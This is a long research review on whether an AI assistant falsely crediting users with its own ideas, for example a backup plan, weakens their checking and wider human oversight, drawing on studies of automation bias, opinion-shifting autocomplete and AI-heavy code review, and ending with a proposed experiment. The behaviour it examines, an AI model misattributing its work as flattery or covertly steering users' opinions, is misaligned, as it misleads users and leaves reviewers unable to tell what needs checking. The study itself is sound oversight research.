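Wrongly crediting a user with the assistant's plan might do some good if people test a plan harder when they expect to be blamed for it. A person who thinks the plan is the assistant's can tell herself that an expert system has already done the thinking, or that nobody could reasonably blame her for trusting it. On this view, "my suggestion" is the riskier wording because it lets the user leave the checking to someone else.

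Experiments support the idea that responsibility makes people check automated advice. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of watching and checking for themselves. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors caused by this tendency. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment, in which 52 students did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not accountable.

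Experienced professionals may respond differently to accountability. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots on airline-style cockpit automation of the kind they already flew with. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This is what we would expect if a sense of responsibility has to come from within, as it might for someone who believes a plan is her own.

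However, the researchers found this link only after the experiment, and they had not controlled how accountable the pilots felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The pilots also felt responsible for handling automation they had not designed. People can be fully responsible for checking an idea they know came from elsewhere, and most professional oversight depends on this. The charity's director will hold the office manager answerable for lost donor records, regardless of who thought of the nightly overwrite.

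So mistaking an AI's idea for their own can make people more careful only if they feel less responsible for ideas they know are an AI's. Wei and colleagues found some signs of this in the survey of AI-assisted tasks. One respondent, who did not understand much of the code an AI had produced, would not consider it their own work and expected to be annoyed if they ever had to fix it. They wrote, "I don't even feel responsible for it." According to Wei and colleagues, people who could not understand what the AI had made felt little responsibility for maintaining or defending it.

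This is the survey's strongest support for the view that people are more careful with work they feel they own, but it is weak. The sample was small and self-selected, and nobody measured whether respondents checked the work they owned more than the work they disowned. Ownership is also hard to separate from understanding, since another respondent did not feel that the AI's output was "mine" because they knew too little about the topic to evaluate it. Telling either respondent "this was your idea" might have made them feel more responsible, but it would not have helped them find a bug.

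Checking an AI's work could also make people feel more ownership of it, rather than the other way around. Some respondents felt that work was more their own after they had rejected bad output from the AI, because seeing what they disliked helped them decide what they wanted. People who checked closely would then report more ownership, even if ownership did nothing to make them check. When an assistant credits users with an idea as a compliment, they haven't gone through this process of finding fault.

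### The doubts of a real author

People may also be better at checking their own ideas because they know what else they could have chosen. Koehler used this to explain why people were less confident in hypotheses they had come up with themselves. Koehler and Harvey describe the 1994 experiments, in which people answered an open question, such as which film would win the Oscar for Best Picture, and said how confident they were. Other people then rated the same answers. On general knowledge questions, the people who had come up with the answers were less confident than the raters, and their confidence was a better guide to which answers were right.

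Koehler found that people who named a film themselves were more cautious about its chances of winning than people who were only shown the choice, whereas Trouche and colleagues found people lax with their own arguments. Someone who names a film has just considered two or three others, and still has them in mind when judging how likely it is to win. People who only see the chosen film tend to ask whether it will win, without listing its rivals.

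Koehler and Harvey repeated the comparison with three kinds of task. In every case the two groups judged identical answers:

| Task | Author's confidence | Other people's confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a country from its outline and a few facts | 38% | 50% | 32% |
| Dating a historical event | 43% | 47% | 23% |
| Choosing a drug and dose for a simulated patient | 60% | 53% | 27% |

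For the dates, "right" means that the true year fell within a range around the author's guess. The difference in confidence there was small enough to be chance. For the countries, authors were overconfident by 6 percentage points and the others by 18. Authors were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koehler and Harvey measured this with a score called resolution, which is zero when a person is right no more often at high confidence than at low. Authors scored 0.124 and the others 0.089, and the highest possible score on these problems was about 0.19.

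The result reversed in the medical task, where authors were more confident than the others but no better at telling which prescriptions would work. This task is the closest of the three to a backup plan, because people chose a course of action and could not look up a correct answer. Koehler and Harvey could not say what caused the reversal. Unlike the other two tasks, the medical task gave people some control over the outcome and monthly updates on the patient. The researchers also suggest that people might play down their confidence in a quiz, where being sure and wrong is embarrassing, but feel that they need confidence to justify a treatment. If so, responsibility would not always make an author more careful.

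A user falsely credited with a plan may become attached to it without gaining an author's doubts. Two of Koehler's other results support this worry. When he gave everyone a fixed list of options, authors were more confident in their choice than other people. When authors did an unrelated task before rating their answer, their confidence rose to match everyone else's. Their caution therefore seems to have come from having the alternatives fresh in mind rather than from authorship alone. The second result is less secure. Koehler and Harvey also made some authors wait before rating their answers, and it made no difference, possibly because they spent the wait identifying more countries.

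People who read someone else's answer may not easily come to doubt it as its author would. Koehler and Harvey asked some people to write down an alternative before rating another person's answer. In the country task, these people were about as confident in the original answer as those who hadn't written one down (52% against 50%). After seeing one answer, people may think only of others close to it, as they did with the historical dates. If the office manager tries to think of other plans after reading the assistant's, she may come up with overwriting the copy weekly instead of nightly, and feel reassured that she has considered the options.

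Working on an idea can also make it seem more likely to be right. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of earlier studies, reports that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. The review's explanation is that they temporarily assume it is true and see how well it fits the evidence. A user who spends an hour turning the assistant's plan into instructions for colleagues does something similar. She may end up knowing the plan as well as if she had written it, and more confident in it, without ever having asked whether it should work differently.

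All of this would still be true if the assistant had said "my suggestion", which wouldn't give her the alternatives either. But the honest wording might remind her that the assistant chose to keep only one copy, and that she hasn't yet thought about that choice. No experiment appears to have tested whether false credit leads people to assume they have already weighed an idea.

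## What happens when people write an AI's suggestions into their own text?

In the examples so far, the office manager has read the assistant's plan and approved it. But people also use an AI's suggestions in their own sentences. Suppose she types "To keep our records safe, we should" in an email to her director. Her email program suggests "copy the database every night and replace the previous copy", and she accepts. The plan is now part of an argument under her name, although nobody has told her that it was her idea. Writing with a biased assistant can shift people's opinions, but researchers know much less about whether it makes them miss errors.

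### Biased autocomplete

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's opinions affected both what these people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group had no help. A second saw phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them by pressing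 tab. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

People who had autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who had no help. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list. In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier to see whose views changed. People who wrote with the biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group did not.

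Most participants did not notice the bias or its influence on them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The shift in their own views may partly explain this answer, since people who have adopted an assistant's view tend to find it reasonable.

In the second experiment, warning people about the assistant's bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions, whether the warning came before they wrote or straight afterwards. So people can know that an assistant is biased and still be influenced by it. However, the warnings described the assistant in general and did not point out which suggestions were one-sided.

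Autocomplete may have had a larger effect than the list for reasons other than people making the arguments their own. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the effect to people taking biased views into their writing. But people who read the list also wrote an essay afterwards and could have used the list's arguments in it. Autocomplete also differed from the list because it offered its arguments repeatedly, when people had paused for words, and in a form that fitted the sentence they were writing.

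### Do people persuade themselves by writing?

Psychologists have long suspected that people change their minds to match what they write. Sterling Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons why this might happen with autocomplete:

- People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe, and adjust their opinion to fit. Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance.
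- People may work out what they think by looking at what they have written, much as an observer would. This is called self-perception.
- Writing for one side may keep that side's arguments fresh in people's minds. This is called biased scanning.

Self-perception depends most on who people think supplied the words. If the office manager remembers that her email program suggested replacing the previous copy, she can infer little about her own view from the sentence. If she thinks the idea was hers, she may conclude that she must have had a reason for it. Biased scanning could affect her even if she knew where the words came from. The autocomplete experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

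Older research on essay writing is somewhat relevant. In the usual experiment, people write in favour of something they oppose, and some are reminded that they are free to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that those reminded will change their opinions more, because they can't blame the instructions for what they wrote. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, note that many classic studies had only about 20 people per group. One had reported a very large effect (d = 2.40) from groups of ten, and they repeated it with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories.

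The replication by Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference in attitude change between people reminded of their freedom and people simply told to write. But writing against their own view did change people's attitudes compared with writing about something neutral, so both the theory's critics and its defenders can find some support in the results. Writing an argument therefore seems to influence people even when they know somebody else chose the conclusion, which counts against the idea that they must regard a position as their own before writing can shift their opinion. However, the study varied how free people felt, not whether they thought the arguments were theirs, and everyone had to come up with their own arguments.

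Authorship would matter even less if biased suggestions changed the minds of people who never used them. Dolan reports that opinions shifted "even among" the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted no suggested words. Williams-Ceci makes a weaker claim in the same article, that attitudes shifted "even including" these people. Scientific American also describes a shift that includes them.

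An average shift of nearly half a point "even including" the people who accepted nothing does not show that those people moved. If the 30% who accepted nothing did not move at all and the other 70% moved by 0.64 points, the average shift would still be 0.45 points. To show that suggestions influence people who reject them, researchers need a separate result for that group. They also need to account for these people having chosen to reject the suggestions, perhaps because they disagreed with the assistant from the start. The second experiment is better suited to this because it recorded what each person thought beforehand.

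People who accept none of an AI's words could still persuade themselves by writing their own argument on a subject it raised. For example, someone can reject a suggested sentence about online bullying and then write their own sentence about it. Even a clear shift in opinion among these people would therefore not show that authorship is irrelevant.

### How suggestions become the default

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They asked 19 people to write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then immediately interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. They also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment.

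A suggestion appeared whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. The people interviewed said they then stopped working out what to say and read the suggestion, mainly to see whether they agreed. "For me, suggestions are more like a default", one said. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong!" Each point may have been fair, but the assistant had chosen which points to raise.

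People who check only whether they agree with a suggestion can easily miss what it leaves out. The office manager can agree that the charity needs backups, that they should run every night and that disk space is limited. She may still not ask what happens if the latest copy is corrupted, because nothing in the suggested sentence prompts the question.

Some people stopped checking whether they even agreed with the suggestions. Two interviewees said they began to trust the assistant after several good suggestions, and one described pressing tab without reading to the end of the sentence. This is direct but anecdotal evidence that people put in less effort. However, they said they did this because they trusted the assistant, not because they believed they had written the sentences themselves.

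Most people nevertheless felt in control. One noticed during the interview that they had drifted from their neutral position, but was comfortable with this because "I can always change it". That only helps if the writer sees a reason to make a change. When people did edit, they often shortened the text, put it in their own words or added a personal experience, while keeping the assistant's main point. Editing this way could also make the source harder to remember, since Zindulka and colleagues' participants were worst at identifying an idea as the AI's when they had written the sentence themselves.

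Three of the 19 people found the assistant intrusive. One disliked its cheerful suggestions about social media and wrote against them, and another typed quickly to stop it from interrupting. As in Trouche and colleagues' experiments, people were more critical when they disagreed.

Session records show that people spent time on the suggestions. On average, those with an assistant took 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than those without one. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that this would have been only 72 seconds if people had paused as often as those writing alone. They conclude that people spent at least 37 seconds of a four-minute task evaluating suggestions. People therefore examined much of the text they accepted, but often only to see whether they could go along with it.

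The assistant also influenced what people wrote about. People given a critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those given a positive one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and connecting with people around the world. Because the original experiment assigned the assistants at random, this is good evidence that the assistants caused the difference.

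The suggestions also seem to have influenced sentences that people composed themselves. People who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it at all, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. These figures are less secure because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so someone already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues accept that their work is "not strictly causal", and the assistant they studied was more opinionated than most people's email software.

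### Approving a distorted version of one's own opinion

An AI assistant can change what a writer seems to think even when it hasn't been told to take sides. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested three ordinary models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o). They asked 1,501 UK adults about three political proposals each. For each proposal, people rated how much they agreed, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A model then wrote its own version from either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and people could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

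People edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and most of the changes were minor. When asked which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they chose the AI's in 63.0% of cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. In about half of the cases where people preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

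Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The AI versions changed how the writers came across on all 29 of the qualities that Röttger and colleagues measured. The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find such changes. Some of the results, all on scales from 0 to 100, were:

| How the AI version came across | Average change in rating | Acceptability to writers |
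|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in its political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Most writers did not want an AI to make their opinions seem more extreme, yet the paragraphs they approved did so on average. They may not have noticed, or may have accepted it because the writing was clearer.

Röttger and colleagues ran a second study with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a warning before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing between the two versions. Different groups were warned about changes that writers tend to welcome, changes they tend to dislike, or both. Writers who saw no warning edited 23.1% of the AI's paragraphs and strictly preferred the AI's version in 57.8% of cases. None of the warnings reliably changed either figure.

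Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk probably does not explain why writers prefer the AI's text. But writers who know that AI tends to exaggerate may still not notice when it exaggerates their own opinion, because an average change of 4.5 points out of 100 could be hard to see in a single paragraph. Each group also had only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in how often people edited.

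A third study suggests that writers were also trading off faithfulness to their own position against how they came across. A system generated several versions of each paragraph and picked the one it predicted would stay closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers strictly preferred the AI's version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The chosen paragraphs also made writers seem less clear, confident and knowledgeable than the usual AI versions did, which may be why writers preferred them less often.

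The writers in these studies had just written their own paragraphs and knew which ones came from the AI. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to an AI, so that he knows the idea started with him. Röttger and colleagues' writers had also written first, and most still preferred the AI's version. Writing first may help people remember which ideas were theirs, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep them.

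Polish alone may discourage people from editing a text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that when academic authors did not know a text's source, they judged AI-written text closer to ready for submission and intended to change it less. If the office manager forgot that an AI had written her backup instructions, she might still edit them less because they look finished.

### Why a change of opinion is not a missed error

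These studies show that people often adopt an AI's wording and ideas with few changes, even when they know the source, and that general warnings do little to prevent this. They do not show that people miss more mistakes when they think the ideas are their own. No participants were falsely credited with the AI's ideas, and the main results concern opinions and preferences, which can't be marked correct or incorrect.

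One suggestion in the autocomplete experiments was that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. The assistant presented this disputed legal claim as fact. Like a rating of an idea, a half-point shift in opinion doesn't show whether someone looked into the claim or accepted it without thinking about it. An assistant could also shift opinions by correcting people's mistakes, for example by persuading the office manager to keep several backups.

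Röttger and colleagues come closer to measuring errors, because they could compare readers' impressions with what writers said about themselves. The AI's versions gave readers a less accurate impression of the writers than the writers' own paragraphs did. But a writer might knowingly accept this for clearer prose, so not every inaccuracy was necessarily an oversight.

In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed, so the researchers could count the errors students missed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with invented references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. Requiring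 a written reason for each decision reduced acceptance of the flawed suggestions to 41%.

Students rejected 35% of the flawed suggestions and 19% of the sound ones, so their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, is z(0.35) − z(0.19) ≈ 0.49. This is only slightly better than guessing and about as low as the "less discerning" reviewer's score in the invented backup example. These students knew that the suggestions came from an AI.

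People can also let spelling and grammar mistakes from an AI's suggestions into their text. In Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues' *From Use to Oversight* (2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. All of them noticed mistakes in some suggestions. Half had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half had watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. Those who saw the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors.

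Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. The result needs repeating, since a pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite and fewer people in the longer-video group were native English speakers. But it shows why counting errors directly matters. People who saw the longer video found the assistant easier to use, so a survey of their impressions alone would have made the explanation look like an improvement.

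Mistakes in content can be harder to spot than spelling mistakes. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied beginners revising AI drafts of audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. Most left some subtle errors in place, and errors about where things were in the scene were especially hard to spot. Rewriting could also add mistakes. One participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce.

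## How much could mistaken authorship weaken human oversight, and how could it be measured?

Organisations that use AI often have a person review its proposals as a safeguard. If the reviewer mistakes the AI's proposal for her own idea, she checks it as if it were her own work, and perhaps nobody else checks it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. "Deliberate" here means that an organisation has explicitly given someone this job and trained them for it. Suppose the charity has a rule that a second person must approve any change an AI proposes to its systems. The office manager would follow the rule if she remembered that the backup plan came from the assistant. If she thinks the plan is hers, she has no reason to believe the rule applies,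 so no second person checks the plan, however carefully she checks it herself.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) looks for the conditions that make a human overseer effective. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The office manager still has causal power, because she can refuse to run the script, and she still wants the donor records to be safe. But she loses part of her epistemic access, which is her knowledge of what she oversees. She can read every line of the script, but she doesn't know that an AI chose to keep only one copy or that nobody at the charity considered keeping more.

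The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, the harm from mistaken authorship depends on how many more flaws people miss when they believe an AI's ideas are their own.

### A simple model of missed errors

Suppose an AI proposes e flawed ideas, and people believe that a share m of them are their own. People catch a share dA of the flawed ideas they know are the AI's, and a share dS of those they think are their own. (Both are plain proportions, unrelated to the effect size d or the measure d′.) If everyone knew where every idea came from, people would miss e(1 − dA) flaws. With some mistaken authorship, they miss:

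e(1 − m)(1 − dA) + e·m(1 − dS)

The difference between the two is the number of extra errors missed:

e·m·(dA − dS)

The first two rows below show the effect of a large drop in checking, and the others show what happens when one value changes. All the catch rates are invented.

| Illustrative case | m | dA | dS | Flaws missed out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the source | 0 | 0.6 | n/a | 4.0 |
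| People check "their own" ideas much less | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Fewer people mistake the source | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People check "their own" ideas a little less | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| People check "their own" ideas more | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

In the second row, the extra errors are 10 × 0.62 × 0.2 = 1.24. In the last row, dS is higher than dA, so the number of extra errors is negative, which means mistaken authorship prevents errors. We don't know which case is realistic, because nobody has measured dA and dS for the same ideas.

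The value of 0.62 for m comes from Zindulka and colleagues, who tested people's memory a week later on ideas they had written up in their own words. It may be much too high for a user who checks a plan as soon as it arrives. When the chatbot had also put its ideas into words, people claimed only 21% of them, and someone who asks for a finished script is closer to that case. In the model, m should also be the share of flawed ideas that people claim, but Zindulka and colleagues did not sort ideas by quality. If people are keener to claim good ideas than bad ones, m will be lower for flawed ideas.

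The drop in the catch rate from 0.6 to 0.4 may also be too steep. Gregg and colleagues found that people were more favourable to theories about imaginary aliens, by 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations, when told the theories were their own. If the effect is the same size here, a catch rate of 0.6 would fall to between 0.47 and 0.51. With m at 0.62, people would miss 0.6 to 0.8 extra flaws out of ten, instead of 1.24.

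Mistaken authorship also adds less harm if people catch few flaws in work they know is an AI's. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who could only accept or reject suggestions rejected 35% of the flawed ones. If similar students never rejected a suggestion they mistook for their own, they would miss at most 10 × 0.62 × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 more flaws in every ten flawed suggestions. They would miss 6.5 of the ten even if they knew the source of every suggestion, so an organisation with reviewers like these should worry more about dA than about mistaken authorship.

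The model so far includes only missed flaws, but people who check less strictly also reject fewer good ideas. Suppose the AI proposes 90 sound ideas along with the ten flawed ones, and people reject 80% of flawed ideas and 20% of sound ones when they know the source. If they are more lenient with ideas they believe are theirs, and reject only 66% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones, they miss about 0.9 extra flaws but keep about 5.6 good ideas they would have rejected. This does more harm than good only if a missed flaw is more than about six times as harmful as a lost good idea, as losing the donor records surely would be. If people instead become worse at telling flawed ideas from sound ones, and reject 60% of the flawed ones and 40% of the sound ones, they miss about 1.2 extra flaws and also reject about 11 more good ideas.

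Ordinary forgetting might do less harm than false credit, because people who forget also mistake some of their own ideas for the AI's. Suppose the AI and the person each had ten flawed ideas, and the person caught 60% of the flaws in ideas they thought were the AI's and 40% in ideas they thought were their own, as before. At the average rates from Zindulka and colleagues' memory model (35% of the AI's ideas claimed, 26% of the person's disowned), the two kinds of mistake would largely cancel out, leaving about 0.2 extra missed flaws. False credit has no such offset because it only leads people to claim the AI's ideas.

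### Reviewers who think a person had the idea

If the office manager takes the plan to her director and says, "I've worked out how to do our backups," the director will review it as a colleague's idea and probably won't be able to tell that it came from an AI. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, studied 28 developers working on code from GitHub Copilot and told only half of them that a language model had written it. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the developers were unreliable at recognising machine-written code without help, and those who knew the source did more to verify it.

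Reviewers say the source matters to them. *Plausible Is Not Enough* reports a survey of 239 software practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging them. In the survey, 61.1% said they required more evidence for a change written by an AI. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a person's. They were also more likely to think they should work through the critical cases themselves before approving an AI's change than a person's. A reviewer who did that for the backup plan might well ask what happens if the latest copy is corrupted.

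But people may not do what they say they would. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an AI label made no clear difference to the decisions of the 385 developers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an older experiment in which 37 student reviewers accepted machine-labelled changes slightly less often, but the machine was a repair tool from before language models.

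Mistaken authorship could also mislead later reviewers about whose expertise lies behind an idea. Practitioners in the survey gave less weight to an author's track record and familiarity with that part of the system when the author was an AI. The director may assume that the office manager thought about corrupted data because she has run the database for years, although she didn't use that experience to design this plan. If the director asks her why she keeps only one copy, she may make up a reason, as Wu's participants did for replies they had never chosen.

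A second reviewer still helps, even one who is mistaken about the source. Suppose the director catches 60% of the flaws in known AI ideas that get past the office manager. When everyone knows the source, 1.6 of the ten flaws in the illustrative example get past both of them. That rises to 2.1 if mistaken authorship affects only the office manager's checking, and to 2.8 if the director also catches only 40% of the flaws in ideas the office manager wrongly presents as hers. These figures assume that each flaw is equally easy to spot, but in practice the flaws one person overlooks are often hard for others to see too.

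Groups may also be vulnerable because members may not know that a colleague's idea came from an AI. In *Who's Sense is This?*, a position paper without data, Cheng and Houben (2026) argue that an AI's early interpretation of messy information can make people focus on it before they have verified it. In their example, an AI used in a criminal investigation fills gaps in the evidence with assumptions. If a detective later presents the resulting theory as their own hunch, colleagues will have less reason to ask which links the AI assumed.

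### Error reports that blame the wrong source

If the office manager remembers the plan as hers when the backup fails, she will report a human mistake. The charity may then send her on a course and not record the error as the assistant's. Zindulka and colleagues point out that people in this position could also come to think less of their own expertise.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single AI outputs as they appear, people who watch performance over time and decide whether to retrain or redesign the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual rules. The last two groups often depend on records. Suppose ten of an AI's 100 proposals are flawed, and all ten flaws eventually come to light. If people remember 62% of the flawed proposals as their own, the log will contain 3.8 AI errors instead of 10, plus 6.2 errors wrongly attributed to people. A reader of that log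 may decide that the AI needs less checking. The catch rate dA could then fall for every idea, including those whose source everyone knows.

The 62% figure applies better to error reports than to first checks, because people often write reports days or weeks after the work. But a person investigating a failure can usually reread the chat, and people may be quicker to remember that an AI was involved once an idea has failed. Some will also blame the AI for their own mistakes, so a log could attribute some of the AI's mistakes to people and some of people's mistakes to the AI.

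### What happens to code review when AI writes more of the code

No workplace study appears to have measured m, dA or dS. The best field evidence comes from code review, where researchers can see how much attention people give to work labelled as an AI's.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried its "created-by-ai" label, and each reviewer had about twice as many to handle as before.

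| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues also compared labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 announcement, labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. They were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. This fits the idea that people look a little harder when they know an AI did the work. However, the company didn't assign the labels at random, and the labelled pull requests may have been more complex in ways He and colleagues could not measure.

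Workload may have mattered more than labels. Suppose that human reviewers catch 60% of the flaws in whatever they review and that automated reviewers catch none. If the share of work that humans review fell from 89% to 68%, missed flaws would rise from 4.7 to 5.9 out of ten, about the same increase as in the illustrative authorship example. Automated reviewers presumably do catch some flaws, and the company saw no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes. That share is what He and colleagues cite as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but many defects never lead to such a reversal.

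Public projects show why a count of human comments can overstate oversight. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by AI agents and by people in the same GitHub projects. The agents' pull requests went unreviewed 29% of the time, compared with 35% for people's. But among the reviewed pull requests, 8% of the agents' and 25% of people's were reviewed only by humans. About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' work were commands to an AI agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with fewer than 2% on people's work. Similarly, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review, which could mean closer scrutiny or just more back-and-forth.

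The same pressure appears in AI research, where overlooked errors could affect later AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects from early 2024 to mid-2026, during which the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Human review became less common for pull requests both with and without signs of AI use. Weighting the data by contributor removed the gap between the two groups. Some pull requests without such signs probably also contained AI work, since the analysis could count only traceable use.

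None of these records shows what developers believed about their own work. A developer who has directed an agent may accept that the change should carry an AI label and still think the design was their own. Only an experiment that changes this belief can show whether it affects how much developers check the AI's work.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The experiment could build on Tao and colleagues' method of mixing sound and flawed suggestions, and would go as follows:

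1. Each participant reads about a practical problem, such as protecting a small charity's records, and types a sentence or two about what worries them. This gives them a small contribution, so that false credit is believable.
2. An assistant presents eight suggestions, four sound and four with a planted flaw. Everyone gets the same eight.
3. For a random third of participants, the assistant calls each suggestion "your idea". For another third it says "my suggestion", and for the rest it gives nobody credit. The tone is equally friendly in all three versions.
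4. Participants can open reference pages or run a simulated test, such as restoring a lost file. They then accept or reject each suggestion.
5. After the last decision, they say who first thought of each suggestion and, separately, how much it feels like theirs.

The version without credit would show what causes any difference between the other two. If people check less when they read "your idea" than when nobody is credited, false credit does harm. If they check more when they read "my suggestion" than when nobody is credited, the honest wording works as a warning, and an assistant that credits nobody would lose that benefit too.

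Participants must be able to recognise the planted flaws, because otherwise a miss would show only that they didn't know enough. One solution, used in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), is to have participants answer questions and rate their confidence, then have the assistant argue against the correct answer they were surest of. Their average confidence in those answers was 95%. For the backup problem, researchers could instead test beforehand whether similar people spot each flaw when told to look for one.

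The belief questions come last because asking them earlier would draw attention to the source. They are needed because a label that people don't believe can have its own effects. MIT Media Lab's *Same Feedback, Different Source* reports that learners did worse when they were told feedback came from a human and didn't believe it. A participant who thinks "that wasn't my idea" might become suspicious and check everything, or lose interest and stop checking.

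Researchers should not exclude the people who don't believe the credit, because those who remain may be unusual, as in Trouche and colleagues' experiments. It would be better to compare everyone in the "your idea" group with everyone in the "my suggestion" group, then divide the difference in catch rates by the difference in belief. Suppose 40% of the first group think the ideas were theirs, compared with 10% of the second, and that the groups catch 54% and 60% of the flaws. The estimated effect of the belief is then:

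(0.54 − 0.60) / (0.40 − 0.10) = −0.20

This is the drop from dA to dS among people whose belief the wording changed. The calculation assumes that the wording affects checking only by changing what people believe. Gregg and colleagues' result casts some doubt on that assumption, but comparing the groups directly would still show whether the wording does harm.

### What to record

A rating of each suggestion would not be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is something people do, as opposed to a feeling or an attitude, so the experiment should record what participants did:

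- how long they spent on each suggestion
- which reference pages they opened and which tests they ran
- how many flawed and how many sound suggestions they rejected

The last of these gives d′ and a separate measure of leniency. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same approach, called signal detection, to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The approach has also worked with chatbots. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists an experiment on a polite quiz assistant that measured both quantities.

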